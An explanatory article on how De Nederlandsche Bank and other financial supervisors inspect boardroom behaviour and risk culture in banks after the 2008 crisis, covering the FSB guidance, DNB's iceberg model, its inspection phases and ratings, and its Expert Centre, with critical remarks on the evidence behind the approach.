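# How financial regulators supervise behaviour and risk culture in banks, and whether the approach could work for AI developers

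## Why bank supervisors turned to culture after the 2008 crisis

In behaviour and culture supervision, a financial regulator examines how the people who run a bank or insurer make decisions, lead, communicate and deal with one another, on the theory that their habits can endanger the institution just as bad loans can. The Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), started it in 2010. According to a column on VoxEU, a site for economic policy research, DNB was the first supervisor to treat culture and behaviour as risk factors. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) and the European Central Bank (ECB) have since built their own programmes. The practice could also be a model for overseeing frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. It grew out of the 2008 financial crisis and one interpretation of why banks with proper boards,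 committees and risk departments had failed.

### What a bank supervisor does

Prudential supervision is the continuing oversight of whether a financial institution is sound enough to meet its obligations, such as a bank's promise to repay its depositors. Supervisors have power over banks because a company needs a licence to take deposits from the public. In return for the licence, a bank must report its figures, admit inspectors, get the supervisor's approval for board candidates and keep enough capital. A bank that falls short may face orders, fines, limits on its business or, at worst, the loss of its licence.

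Most supervisory work never reaches court. A supervisor deals with the same banks year after year and wants problems fixed before they cost money, while a court case is slow and public. Publicity can also cause the very failure the supervisor was trying to prevent, because depositors who learn that the central bank doubts their bank may withdraw their money. So the supervisor usually writes to the board in confidence, meets it, sets a deadline and comes back to check. DNB's *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture*, a 2015 handbook for fellow supervisors, contains only anonymised examples, because DNB holds that trust between banks and supervisors depends on keeping such information private. As a result, outsiders cannot check much of what DNB reports about its own success.

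*Beyond Finance* (Sparrow, Pazarbasioglu and colleagues, 2014) is a collection of talks from a seminar at DNB. In it, Ceyla Pazarbasioglu, then a deputy director at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), conveyed the breadth of the job by describing supervisors as "midwife, cop, judge and undertaker in one". She said a good supervisor knows a bank's risks in detail, stays sceptical in good times, keeps up with new products and follows every finding, however small, through to a remedy. Restraining a reckless bank during a boom is unpopular, but she thought it was perhaps the best thing a supervisor can do to prevent failures.

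### Capital, and what the ratio leaves out

Bank capital is, roughly, the funding a bank does not have to pay back, which consists of the money shareholders put in and the profits the bank has kept. It absorbs losses before they reach depositors. Because some assets are more likely to lose value than others, the rules give each kind a weight, and the weighted total is called risk-weighted assets. The capital ratio is capital divided by risk-weighted assets.

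Suppose a bank holds €100 million of government bonds, €100 million of home mortgages and €100 million of company loans, with risk weights of 0%, 50% and 100%. Its risk-weighted assets are 0 + 50 + 100 = €150 million. With €15 million of capital, its capital ratio is 15/150, or 10%. If €6 million of the company loans go bad and the bank recovers nothing, capital falls to €9 million, risk-weighted assets to €144 million and the ratio to 6.25%, below the basic minimum of 8% in the international Basel rules. A supervisor who thinks a bank is badly run can also impose a capital add-on, which raises the required ratio for that bank alone. On the original balance sheet, an add-on of two percentage points would raise the capital requirement by €3 million.

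The ratio reflects a loss only after the bank has recognised it, and does not show whether anyone in the boardroom questioned those company loans when the bank made them. DNB describes its work before the crisis as mainly backward-looking and centred on financial risks, systems and controls. The VoxEU column argues that undesirable behaviour is at the root of later solvency and liquidity problems, which would mean that a supervisor who waits for the ratio to change acts too late.

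### Culture, governance, conduct and the three lines

Governance is the formal arrangement of power in a company, including who sits on the board, which committee approves what, and who reports to whom. The VoxEU column defines culture as the shared values and standards that underlie the behaviour and attitudes of staff. Conduct is what the company and its people do, above all to customers and markets. For example, a bank's governance would look sound if its risk committee met every month with full papers. But if nobody on the committee contradicted the chief executive because the last person who did so lost his post, the bank would have a culture problem. If the bank then sold its customers a product that several committee members privately thought unsuitable, it would also have a conduct problem.

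Supervisors have mostly confined themselves to risk culture, the part of a company's culture that bears on risk. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities internationally, borrowed a definition from the banking industry's own association, the Institute of International Finance, when it drafted guidance on risk culture. The FSB's *Guidance on Supervisory Interaction with Financial Institutions on Risk Culture* (2013) defines it as the norms of behaviour that determine an organisation's collective ability to "identify and understand, openly discuss and act on" risk. FSB (2014) defines it as norms, attitudes and behaviours related to risk awareness, risk taking and risk management. The industry's definition is useful because it explicitly includes discussion, and a risk that someone has spotted is no less dangerous if nobody will mention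 it.

Banks divide their risk duties into three lines. The first is the business units that take the risks, such as a lending desk that decides whether to make a loan and is responsible for it. The second is the risk and compliance functions, which set limits and object when the desk goes too far. The third is internal audit, which checks afterwards whether the other two did their work. *Corporate governance principles for banks*, issued in 2015 by the Basel Committee, which writes the international standards, combines this division with an emphasis on sound risk culture. Its first principle, as quoted by the legal information service Better Regulation, makes the board responsible for approving and overseeing the bank's corporate culture along with its strategy. Combining the three lines with risk culture makes sense because a bank can have all three on paper while its risk officers have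 learned not to challenge a lending desk that earns most of the profit. In its draft, the FSB asked boards to have a clear view of such "unusually profitable parts of the business" and to subject them to credible challenge.

### Sound structures, poor behaviour

In February 2009 the British prime minister asked Sir David Walker, a senior adviser to Morgan Stanley, to review how UK banks governed themselves. *A Review of Corporate Governance in UK Banks and other Financial Industry* (Walker, 2009) attributes the request to "critical loss and failure" across the banking system. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2009), the premise of Walker's July draft was that the failings of bank boards had much more to do with patterns of behaviour than with the boards' form or organisation, and Walker told The Independent that leadership mattered most.

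DNB came to the same view. It wrote in the 2015 handbook that the behaviour of boards and managers "was below standard", and that the governance structures they worked within had not been the main problem. In 2013, *Risk Culture in Financial Organisations*, a research report from the London School of Economics, already treated it as widely agreed that failures of culture were central to the crisis. Andrew Bailey, then head of Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), went further in a 2016 speech that APRA quotes, saying that every major prudential or conduct failing in a firm had a failure of culture among its root causes.

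That last claim is weaker evidence than it sounds. Anyone who looks back at a failed bank will find dominant executives and silent colleagues, but the same search might also find them in banks that came through the crisis unharmed. Showing that culture was a cause would require comparing the two groups, and a list of failures includes only one of them. DNB does refer to "a large body of research" linking culture to financial performance, but the two works it cites there are a survey by de Haan and Jansen, published as a DNB working paper, and DNB's own Financial Stability Report.

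Another explanation for the 2008 crisis was that the supervisors' own behaviour was at fault. Pazarbasioglu reported that IMF assessments since 2000 had found appropriate laws and guidelines in most countries, but much less consistent enforcement. Many supervisors had lacked either the opportunity or the will to say no to a sector that contributed so much to prosperity, and they were often powerless by the time a weak bank's troubles showed up in its results. DNB also accepted this criticism, and wrote in its strategy for 2010 to 2014 that the trend towards lighter supervision had "gone too far". The two explanations are compatible, but the second is a reason for tougher supervision of any kind, and not specifically for hiring people who study boardroom behaviour.

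Supervisors turned to culture partly because governments had already acted on the other problems. APRA observed that most of the global response had gone into strengthening balance sheets, which does nothing about poor behaviour or poor attitudes to risk among decision-makers, and called risk culture "to a large degree, the final frontier". However, Tapestry Networks' *Developing effective and sustainable risk cultures in banks* (2014), a record of conversations among bank directors and supervisors, includes one supervisor's remark that the new approach resembled the supervision of decades ago, which focused on people rather than models.

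### Libor as DNB's example

The scandal over Libor, the London Interbank Offered Rate, gave the argument a concrete example. Libor was a benchmark interest rate, calculated daily from banks' estimates of what it would cost them to borrow from one another, and lenders around the world used it to price mortgages and other products. Traders at several banks got colleagues to skew those estimates to benefit the traders' own positions. DNB's handbook lists the resulting fines as €774 million for the Dutch bank Rabobank, €260 million for the Royal Bank of Scotland and €259 million for Deutsche Bank.

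DNB was more interested in how the banks explained the rigging than in the fines. The banks blamed individuals, dismissed or disciplined them, and treated the matter as closed. According to DNB, Rabobank spoke of rotten apples in the barrel. DNB agreed that the individuals deserved punishment, but it also asked whether faulty leadership, misguided strategy, poor performance management or badly designed incentives had made the rigging possible. A bank that removed only the traders would leave any such problems in place.

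This is a good argument for looking further, but DNB writes only that the manipulation "might be" connected to such problems, and it does not demonstrate the link for any of the three banks. DNB also infers, from the fact that the scandal surfaced five years after 2008, that the conditions behind it had outlived the crisis. This inference is weaker, because misconduct can come to light long after it takes place, and much of the Libor rigging happened before and during the crisis.

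### DNB's three premises

DNB's case for supervising culture has three premises. The first is that more rules are not enough. Capital and liquidity requirements had not prevented the excessive risk-taking that led to the crisis. DNB thought the wave of regulation after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008 was clearly necessary, but that it had limits and created new problems, such as adding to the perception of being in control. A sceptic could answer that the old capital rules were simply too lax and that stricter ones would be enough. The premise shows at most that something is missing, not that culture supervision can supply it.

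DNB's second premise is that the financial system depends on public confidence, which depends in part on how people think banks behave. Surveys showed that trust in banks had fallen, which harmed the wider economy. The FRC's *De Nederlandsche Bank*, a short profile by Britain's Financial Reporting Council, lists restoring trust among the important aims of DNB's strategy at the time and adds that the public must be convinced that change has reached the core of institutions. This is hard to achieve when findings are confidential, because depositors cannot be reassured by boardroom improvements they never hear about. Culture supervision can therefore restore trust only slowly, by preventing scandals.

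DNB's legal basis is the third premise, that behaviour and culture are part of sound business operations. The Dutch Financial Supervision Act requires a bank to organise itself to safeguard "controlled and sound business operations". European guidelines on internal governance also require those who oversee a bank's executives to be ready and able to challenge them. A supervisor can check part of this by using documents to establish the size of the board, its members' expertise and whether papers arrive on time. But whether a director will stand up to a forceful chief executive is a question about behaviour, and DNB concluded that it needed psychological methods as well as legal and financial ones to answer it.

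Malcolm Sparrow, a Harvard professor who spoke at the same DNB seminar as Pazarbasioglu, illustrated the difficulty with two overlapping circles, one for what is illegal and one for what is harmful. Every regulator works where they overlap. A domineering chairman usually breaks no rule, so a supervisor who challenges him is acting on behaviour that is harmful but legal. Sparrow warned that regulators who do this risk being accused of exceeding their mandate, and often respond by enforcing only the letter of the law. DNB faced this accusation early, from its own staff as well as outsiders, along with the complaint that it was doing the work of consultants. It answered by citing its mission to safeguard financial stability. Others have since objected that nobody can regulate culture at all.

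### The Financial Stability Board's guidance of 2014

In November 2012 the international Financial Stability Board (FSB) recommended that supervisors explore ways to assess risk culture formally, particularly at institutions whose failure could bring down others. It published a draft for comment in November 2013 and the final guidance on 7 April 2014. In the accompanying press release, the FSB (2014) called weaknesses in risk culture a root cause of the global financial crisis. In the draft, it had reported only that they were "often considered" one. Julie Dickson, the Canadian superintendent who chaired the FSB group responsible, said that risk culture had "long been an informal part of supervision", meaning that supervisors had always formed a view of a bank's attitude to risk but had not necessarily told its board.

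Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB framework for assessing risk culture and progress report on enhanced supervision* (2014) lists the four indicators in the final guidance. The 2013 draft, which called the third indicator just "effective challenge", describes what a supervisor might look for under each.

| Indicator | What the 2013 draft describes |
|---|---|
| Tone from the top | Directors and senior managers behave as they tell others to, check that middle managers do the same, and have ways to curb dominant personalities |
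| Accountability | Employees at all levels understand the approach to risk and know that they will answer for the risks they take |
| Effective communication and challenge | Decision-making draws out a range of views, and staff can test current practice |
| Incentives | Pay, promotion and other rewards support the risk behaviour that the institution wants |

The FSB wanted supervisors to read the indicators together, and it declined to define a target culture for judging banks. Supervisors were to ask how the board itself assesses the bank's risk culture, what gaps it has found and what it is doing about them. They were also to give weight to the bank's willingness to document all this. In its draft, the FSB warned against letting the exercise become "compliance-driven", but it did not resolve the tension between that warning and giving credit for documentation. A bank that knows its supervisor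 gives such credit will produce documents, which can make its culture look better than it is.

National authorities also drew up their own lists of warning signs. The PRA's *Identifying serious failings in the culture of firms* (June 2014) includes weak risk, compliance and audit functions, especially where they have too little say at board level. Such signs help a supervisor decide where to look, but they are less useful for the harder task of finding out how a board behaves when it faces a difficult decision. The FSB's draft offered little on this beyond a footnote, which mentioned that some authorities had begun to consult or hire behavioural psychologists and that others had compared how different institutions reach decisions; DNB was already doing both.

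## The Dutch method, 2010 to 2015

When the FSB published its final guidance in April 2014, DNB had already been inspecting boardrooms for about three years. DNB's publications suggest two starting dates. DNB writes in its 2015 handbook that the approach began in 2010 and drew on a 2009 policy document, *The Seven Elements of an Ethical Culture*. But *Methods for supervising behaviour and culture*, a DNB brochure for financial institutions and other regulators, covers roughly 30 investigations between May 2011 and December 2012, and the handbook's list of thematic reviews also starts in 2011. DNB most likely launched the programme in 2010 and began inspecting boards in 2011.

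The 2009 policy dealt mainly with behaviour that an outsider could see. DNB then also tried to find out what caused that behaviour, and by 2015 it had a standard procedure for doing so.

### The legal basis

DNB's authority to inspect how a board behaves comes from article 3:17 of the Dutch Financial Supervision Act, which requires controlled and sound business operations. DNB connects this requirement to boardroom behaviour through European law. The article also implements part of an EU directive that requires banks to have robust governance, including clear lines of responsibility and effective ways of managing risk. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes common standards for bank supervision in the EU, issued its guidelines on internal governance under that directive. The guidelines require the people who run a bank and the people who oversee them to interact effectively.

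Dutch financial institutions usually have a management board of executives who run the company and a supervisory board that oversees them. DNB expects supervisory board members to question the executives critically and hold their ground, while also being tactful and maintaining a sense of common interest. DNB itself decided how to judge whether a particular group of people can do this. Insurers and pension funds come under the same or comparable legislation, so DNB inspects them too.

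The legal basis also limits what DNB can demand. Because the duty concerns sound operations, DNB has to connect the behaviour it criticises to the institution's performance, soundness or integrity. For example, dislike between directors is a matter for DNB only if it affects how they run the company.

DNB separately tests whether each candidate for a board post is suitable and reliable, which is known as fit and proper testing. This testing leads to a decision about one person, whereas a culture inspection leads to a judgement about the risks in a group. The staff who do the two jobs share information when necessary, mainly, according to DNB, to give each other context. A director might still reasonably wonder whether frank answers in a culture inspection could count against them later.

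### The iceberg model

DNB adapted its model of culture from Edgar Schein, an American scholar of organisations, who distinguished three levels. Artefacts are the visible results of a culture, such as a company's logo or the way its staff dress. Values are the principles people say are important, such as putting customers first. Basic assumptions are beliefs about people and the world that members take for granted, often without being aware of them. Schein thought a group acquires its assumptions by solving problems. When a way of seeing things works well enough, members come to regard it as correct and teach it to newcomers, so a habit can outlast the circumstances in which it made sense.

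DNB pictures culture as an iceberg, with behaviour above the water, group dynamics below it and mindset at the bottom. These layers do not exactly match Schein's, because DNB puts values in the bottom layer with beliefs and uses the middle layer for relations within the group. This suits a supervisor that mostly studies a board of a few people rather than a company of thousands.

Behaviour means anything a person does that others can see or hear. DNB's inspectors try to keep it apart from their interpretation of it: they can observe that someone is running down the street, but not that he is heading for the subway. They concentrate on three kinds of behaviour:

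- **Decision-making** should be balanced, meaning that the board visibly weighs the risks and the interests of everyone with a stake in the institution, and consistent with the institution's long-term goals.
- **Leadership** is the process of getting others to agree on what needs doing and helping them do it. People without a senior title can lead in this sense, so DNB looks for whoever actually has influence.
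- **Communication** is effective when the listener understands a message as the speaker meant it.

Group dynamics are the patterns in how members of a group interact. DNB's web page *Supervision of governance, behaviour and culture* explains the idea with two questions: whether everyone can make themselves heard, and whether everyone realises how their own behaviour affects the group. At one board meeting, DNB's inspectors saw the chief executive and the finance chief whisper to each other several times while the chairman was speaking. The chief executive sat well back from the table with his arms folded and studied his papers, and another director stared at the ceiling and out of the window. The inspectors suspected a lack of trust, and after the meeting every board member admitted to it.

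Mindset consists of deep-seated beliefs and values that people treat as self-evident. DNB contrasts a trading floor, where many people want excitement and quick results, with an internal audit department, where most people are averse to risk. Mindset is the hardest layer to inspect. In the brochure, DNB lists good and bad practices for the other layers but says that mindset is difficult to translate into such a list.

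A single incident at any level proves little, so DNB wants to know whether a behaviour is coincidental or part of a pattern. Patterns matter because people repeat them automatically and rarely notice them. DNB calls these unnoticed habits blind spots, and sees making boards aware of them as a large part of its job.

### Why DNB prescribes no model culture

Financial institutions often ask DNB what a good culture looks like, and DNB declines to tell them. It argues that every institution has its own habits and circumstances, and it cites contingency theory, the view in management research that there is no single best way to organise or lead a company. It also argues that a supervisor who designed the culture would be doing the board's job, and that a blueprint would encourage the illusion that changing a culture is a mechanical task.

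DNB sets minimum requirements instead, because it believes some behaviour is harmful in any company. Its standard example is groupthink, where members of a group stop voicing doubts and become too confident in their shared course of action. A board can be formal or informal, and make decisions quickly or slowly, as long as somebody will object to a bad idea.

Although DNB refuses to prescribe a culture, its brochure gives boards a fairly detailed picture of a good meeting. It lists as bad practices directors who look at their smartphones during meetings, a chairman who determines the substance of decisions, and a board whose members always sit in the same places and speak in the same order. The good practices include a chairman who draws everyone into the discussion and minutes that record what the board weighed up before each decision. A board that wanted to impress its supervisor could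 make most of these changes within a month.

DNB also considers constructive challenge, or critical debate about the facts and assumptions behind a decision, essential to deciding well. In the research it relies on, disagreement about the task tends to improve decisions while personal conflict tends to spoil them, but one can turn into the other. DNB cites a 2006 study by the psychologist Carsten De Dreu, who found that more conflict within a group went with more innovation and better problem-solving only up to a certain point. An inspector therefore cannot assume that a board whose members raise more objections makes better decisions.

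### The four types of inspection

By 2015 DNB had four types of inspection. Most of its inspections had examined board effectiveness. In these, a team studies how a board makes decisions, leads, communicates and gets along, and whether any of this impairs the board's performance.

A risk culture inspection uses the same model to study decisions about risk, and may cover a trading desk or a compliance department as well as a board. In the trading department of one large institution, DNB found that staff based their decisions mainly on the effect on profit and loss, or on whether a trade stayed within numerical limits. They did not evaluate their trades afterwards, so they never developed shared norms about taking risks or a way of dealing with dilemmas. DNB considered the numbers indispensable, but thought staff relied on them instead of using judgement about individual trades.

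DNB uses root cause analysis for institutions with persistent problems. It does this research off-site and looks for an explanation of the problems in behaviour, group dynamics and mindset.

Inspections of change effectiveness cover a wider part of the organisation and test whether it can carry out a major reform. For example, one institution wanted its service staff to deal directly with customers and their complaints. Until then, the staff had dealt only with intermediaries, using detailed protocols and checklists. DNB saw the staff's dependence on checklists as a threat to the new strategy. For these inspections, DNB agrees the central question with the institution beforehand, because it wants the institution to take an interest in the answer.

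### Choosing an institution

DNB chooses where to inspect based on risk. It identifies some candidates by analysing the whole sector, which can highlight a sudden change of board members or an incident involving a key figure. Others come from the supervisors who deal with an institution day to day.

One request from those supervisors concerned a midsize institution in financial difficulty, with a history of compliance and integrity problems. DNB had already fined it for integrity violations, and there had been an attempt to give risk management a clearer place in the organisation. Neither made much difference, and the institution still took up a disproportionate amount of supervisory time. Its supervisors told their colleagues that they could not grasp "something about the way these people behave", and asked the behaviour and culture team for help.

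DNB does not report how that inspection ended. It keeps such information private, so the handbook contains short episodes from different institutions rather than the full history of any one. The episodes still show what happens in each of the four phases of an inspection, which DNB calls context analysis, risk identification, risk assessment and risk mitigation.

### Context analysis

The inspectors begin by reading about the institution's market, business model, main risks and key people. They also read its governance documents, staff surveys, codes of conduct and incentive schemes. They ask the institution's regular supervisors what they know about it, and whether the relationship between the supervisors and the institution is constructive or full of misunderstanding.

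From this the inspectors develop a central question. At one large institution, for example, the regular supervisors could not tell whether the management board or the supervisory board was in charge. The inspectors mapped the working relationships at the top, including how often the chief executive and the chairman of the supervisory board met and what their contact was like. The supervisory board seemed to be the link between the executives and two main shareholders, so the inspectors decided to examine how effective that board was.

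The inspectors then choose one strategic decision to trace. It might be a merger, a new product or a large reorganisation, but not a routine matter such as credit policy, where calculation can supply more of the answer. DNB uses a specific decision because it helps inspectors get below the surface. Directors asked whether their board welcomes debate will probably say that it does. They will find it harder to be vague about who objected to last year's acquisition, what the chief executive replied and whether the risk department saw the proposal in time.

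The phase ends when the inspectors meet the management board to explain their assumptions and plans. DNB prefers a meeting to a letter because it needs directors to talk openly about colleagues and thinks trust is easier to build in person. The inspectors also acknowledge the difficulty of asking for openness in a relationship the institution cannot refuse. DNB aims for something between distrust and blind trust. It reports that people often say more in interviews than they intended.

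### Risk identification

The team collects evidence with five instruments, starting with documents about the chosen decision, such as minutes, scenario plans and memos. These show whether the board had a clear statement of the problem, considered alternatives, and estimated what might go wrong. In the brochure, DNB criticises both verbatim minutes and extremely sketchy ones, because a reader may be unable to tell from either why the board decided as it did.

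Next, each board member completes a self-assessment questionnaire about the board's decision-making, leadership, communication and group dynamics, and about their own social skills and capacity for reflection. Some directors have sent a curriculum vitae instead, or a letter saying they did not understand the questions. DNB generally insists on an answer. In its view, directors find the questions difficult because many people in the sector rise through technical ability and are not used to examining themselves. Alternatively, some directors may have understood the questions but not wanted to criticise their colleagues in writing to their supervisor.

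The interviews are the most important instrument. At banks and insurers, the inspectors talk to members of both boards, to staff and sometimes to people in the three lines. They have a prepared list of themes but can follow up whatever comes up, and they cover three matters:

- **What people did.** The inspectors compare a director's formal role in the decision with what the director actually did.
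- **Why they did it.** Interviewees describe specific incidents, and the inspectors listen for emotions and recurring words that might reveal a shared belief.
- **What they made of it.** The inspectors ask which behaviour people in the boardroom consider meaningful, and look for contradictions between words and actions.

The sample questions in DNB's brochure include whether the board has ever let an opportunity go because it did not fit the strategy, and whose votes decided the matter. Others are about what makes a good banker and which events in a director's career were formative.

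During one inspection, board members kept using the word "respect", so the inspectors asked each of them what it meant. They concluded that the members were still getting to know one another and were being polite, and they classed the politeness as a risk because it hindered plain criticism. Such findings can depend heavily on interpretation, and another observer might have recorded that the board was considerate.

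The inspectors also survey employees at all levels, which gives them numbers to compare with the interviews. Staff respond to statements on topics such as whether managers act according to the organisation's core values, and answer some questions in their own words. If directors describe themselves as approachable and most employees disagree, the inspectors need to explain the difference.

Finally, two inspectors attend a board meeting to observe how people behave, rather than to follow the substance of the discussion. They note who speaks, how often and for how long, whom the chairman calls on, whose comments change the discussion, and people's facial expressions and posture while others talk. At one meeting, when a director asked a question to clarify the minutes, a colleague told the director to "read more carefully". DNB took this as an example of a personal answer to a factual question,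 the kind of exchange that makes people defensive.

Interviews can also change how inspectors interpret what they see in a meeting. DNB describes what it calls covert opposition, in which everyone appears to go along with a proposal while some privately disagree. Senior executives have told inspectors that they could not raise their concerns with a certain board member because he never listened. An observer who saw only the meeting might take their silence for agreement.

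DNB admits that the observations are controversial, and one objection is that people may behave differently when their supervisor is in the room. Alex Wynaendts, then chief executive of the insurer Aegon, told the magazine *Vrij Nederland* in 2013 that he had wondered whether it would work, but that "within a few minutes it was a totally normal meeting". His account is encouraging, but he was a participant and could not know what his colleagues had decided to leave unsaid. DNB accepts that one meeting is not enough for major conclusions. It usually observes the board late in the inspection and finds that the meeting reinforces the picture from the other instruments. This timing is also a problem, because by then the inspectors know what they expect to see.

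### Risk assessment

Critics have told DNB that inspections which depend on perceptions are subjective. DNB answers that people act on the situation as they see it. If directors believe that the chief executive punishes dissent, they will keep quiet whether or not he would really have punished them, and their silence is what endangers the bank. This is a good defence of collecting perceptions, but it does not protect against inspectors who misread them. DNB tries to deal with that risk in five steps:

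1. Each interviewer sorts their own findings under decision-making, leadership, communication and group dynamics, picks out recurring behaviour, and marks it as a strength or a weakness.
2. The team compares these findings and settles on the main patterns, their causes and the risks they create. It accepts a conclusion only if several instruments point to it.
3. Colleagues who did not take part question the findings. They include supervisors from other parts of DNB and from the Netherlands Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM), the country's other financial supervisor.
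4. The team agrees on a final assessment and a rating of red, orange or green.
5. Colleagues challenge the final assessment again.

DNB wants these challengers to have different backgrounds, because it accepts that an inspector's profession, age and upbringing affect what they notice. Starting with individual findings also gives a forceful team leader less chance to settle the matter before anyone else has formed a view. Both practices resemble the advice that the inspectors give to boards.

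However, agreement between the instruments is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. The inspectors use the documents to write their interview questions and the self-assessments to choose extra topics, and many of the answers come from the same small group of directors. A mistaken idea from the first week could therefore affect the results of several instruments. The outside challengers are the main safeguard, but they judge evidence that the inspection team has selected and organised. DNB also points out that institutions often acknowledge its findings, but a company has good reasons to agree with its supervisor even if the findings are wrong.

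DNB's most detailed example of a finding is about a smaller financial institution that belonged to a larger group and had been making serious losses. Its investment strategy banned a certain class of equities because of heavy past losses. The board still approved a proposal that included them, probably hoping to raise income, and the institution lost a substantial part of its capital.

When DNB examined the decision, it found faults in both the procedure and the behaviour. The board had not involved its risk and compliance officers early in the discussion, so the risk analysis left out several major risks. Directors went straight to a solution without collecting enough information, and considered the possible consequences only superficially. The chief executive pushed the proposal through and obstructed further questions. DNB also noticed excessive optimism throughout the organisation, which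 it thought might be a defence against bad news. People seemed sure that the current year would be better and that the parent company would help if it was not. They had never analysed the previous year's disastrous results.

The board broke its own rule without properly involving the people whose job was to object. An inspector could have established both facts before the equities lost money, so the case does not depend on hindsight. The comments about optimism are more speculative, and DNB qualifies them with "perhaps" and "probably". The case is also a reason to look at procedure and behaviour together, because a rule that risk officers must see every proposal early would have helped only if the chief executive had let them speak.

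The rating that follows an assessment determines how supervisors treat the institution:

| Rating | When change is necessary | Supervisor's attitude | What the supervisor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | At short notice | Healthy suspicion | Sets boundaries, confronts the board, takes formal action and raises the pressure, with force if necessary |
| Orange | In the medium term | Educate and direct | Explains what it expects, confronts the board about the risks and recognises its strengths |
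| Green | Not in the medium term | Trust | Praises what works and makes arrangements to keep it going |

A red rating depends partly on how the board responds. DNB uses it when a board cannot question its own beliefs and does not recognise that its behaviour is risky. An orange rating is for serious risks that usually have not yet led to major financial problems. DNB calls orange the most complex category, because the board may see nothing wrong and there are no losses to point to.

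DNB treats a board's failure to recognise a problem as a sign of a blind spot or of resistance, but a board that doesn't have the problem would also fail to recognise it. If its directors honestly think the inspectors are mistaken, they might seem more in denial the more firmly they argue. The challenge sessions can catch some such errors, but the board is not among the challengers.

### Risk mitigation

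DNB's purpose in an inspection is to get the board to change, rather than to diagnose it, and it thinks reports and letters are a poor way to do this. It relies on the management scholar John Kotter, who argued that people in organisations rarely change because an analysis has convinced them, and more often because they have seen and felt a problem themselves. The inspectors therefore present their findings in a direct conversation, which DNB calls a challenging dialogue, and question the directors' beliefs about how their board works.

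The conversation is meant to produce what the organisational theorist Chris Argyris called double-loop learning, in which people question the assumptions behind their actions. In single-loop learning, they change only the actions. For example, a board with disappointing results might invest in different portfolios without asking whether its business model was the problem. DNB thinks that a board which only corrects the latest mistake will make a similar one later.

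In one such conversation, inspectors told the top managers of a financial institution that they were good at giving messages but not at listening to the replies. The managers rejected the criticism and complained, which supported the inspectors' point. A couple of weeks later, the inspectors returned to discuss the matter with a larger group of staff. In front of this group, the managers admitted that they found it hard to listen and asked for more feedback. According to DNB, communication between the top and lower managers became more open. DNB credits the managers with a change of attitude. It may be right, but managers who know that their supervisor is coming back also have a reason to appear to have changed.

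The inspectors avoid acting as coaches, because responsibility for the culture has to stay with the board. They explain what has to improve and expect the board to work out how. When a chief executive dominates meetings, DNB raises it with the whole board, since the other directors have been letting him do it. The chief executive should hold back, and the others should persist until he has listened. DNB also suggests ways to encourage disagreement, such as appointing a devil's advocate to argue against a proposal and rotating the role so that no one becomes the permanent critic.

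DNB later holds follow-up meetings or inspections to check what the institution has done and whether it has worked. A board may, for example, have hired a coach and rewritten its procedures without anyone speaking more freely. DNB can replace managers, but it treats this as a last resort, partly because a new chief executive may inherit colleagues who are used to keeping quiet.

DNB draws on self-determination theory, from psychology, and tries to get directors to act because they want to rather than because they must. This is in some tension with its power to fine an institution or remove its managers, which means directors always have the second motive as well. The colour ratings are a practical compromise in which DNB uses persuasion unless a board will not listen, and then uses force.

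### What DNB found by 2015

DNB counts 52 inspections up to 2015 in the text of the handbook but 54 in a table, and does not explain the difference. The table lists 20 at banks, 17 at insurers, 11 at pension funds and 6 at trust offices, which administer companies on behalf of clients. If the brochure's 30 or so investigations are part of the same total, more than half of the inspections took place in the first twenty months.

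DNB found serious problems with culture in more than half of the boards it assessed. The share across all Dutch financial boards was probably lower, because DNB chose institutions according to risk, and some of them because their supervisors were already worried. DNB also decided what counted as serious. The figure is therefore better evidence of how often inspectors found something to act on than of the state of the sector.

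DNB published the general results of its board inspections in *Leading by Example* (2013). The most common failing was that directors paid little attention to their own behaviour and to how the group affected their results. DNB also found dominant chief executives with docile colleagues, boards that departed from their strategy and made loss-making decisions, and informal decision-making that largely bypassed the official structure. One management board had planned a yearly session to reflect on its behaviour but went almost two years without one because it kept using the time for matters it considered more important.

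*Capacity for Change* (2014), a joint review with the AFM, examined major reforms at several banks and insurers. Its results were more positive. DNB and the AFM found that employees at all levels were highly motivated and that leaders widely agreed change was urgent. One of the risks was that institutions had taken on many challenges at once without making clear which took priority.

DNB reports that many boards improved after an inspection. Some involved their risk and compliance officers earlier, revised their strategies or went to coaching sessions, and supervisory boards became more willing to raise sensitive matters with executives. DNB concluded that decisions usually improved and risk profiles fell. This is DNB's assessment of its own work. A consultancy's evaluation was also favourable, but the handbook contains no comparison with similar institutions that had no inspection. Some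 of these changes might have happened anyway, since every bank in Europe was under pressure to improve its governance in those years.

DNB writes that its supervision led to the dismissal of board members "in a number of cases", but it does not say how many, or whether DNB insisted on the dismissals or the institutions decided on them themselves.

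## Psychologists as supervisors, from 2011

DNB's existing supervisors lacked the skills for this kind of inspection, so in 2010 DNB began to recruit people who had them. The first recruits were four organisational psychologists (who study how people behave at work), two specialists in managing change and two lawyers with banking experience. They joined a new unit, usually called the Expert Centre for Governance, Behaviour and Culture (Conley, Williams and colleagues, 2019, *Can Soft Regulation Prevent Financial Crises?*).

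### The Expert Centre

The head of the Expert Centre, Wijnand Nuijts, was a lawyer rather than a psychologist. According to Starling Insights' profile *Wijnand Nuijts*, he had practised corporate law and advised on mergers before he joined DNB in 2003. He then ran the department that supervised several large insurance groups and, from 2007, the integrity supervision department, which dealt with issues such as fraud and money laundering. He became head of the centre in January 2011.

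The programme began in his integrity department. DNB gave two staff members seven months, full-time, to read the research on organisational psychology, leadership, decision-making and corporate culture. They used it to work out the principles of the new supervision, and DNB's board then had to approve the launch. One of the psychologists, Mirea Raaijmakers, played a key part in setting up the programme and later wrote the handbook chapter that explains the iceberg model.

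Much of what outsiders know about the team comes from 25 interviews that Conley and three fellow academics held in 2016. They spoke to nine current or former DNB staff, ten people from supervised institutions and six outside advisers. The researchers believed that the nine included everyone who had helped plan or carry out the programme by early 2017, but DNB did not allow them to quote its staff. The interviewees from the industry were those who had accepted an invitation. Smeehuijzen, Conley and colleagues (2018), in *To catch a frisbee*, report the same interviews in Dutch, so the two articles are not independent evidence.

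### How much a small team could do

Smeehuijzen and colleagues wrote that the team had about ten people, and roughly estimated that culture supervision took up 1.5% of DNB's supervisory capacity. When Nuijts visited Australia in about 2018, FINSIA, a professional body for finance workers in Australia and New Zealand, reported that his team of 13 experts had carried out 100 assessments in eight years.

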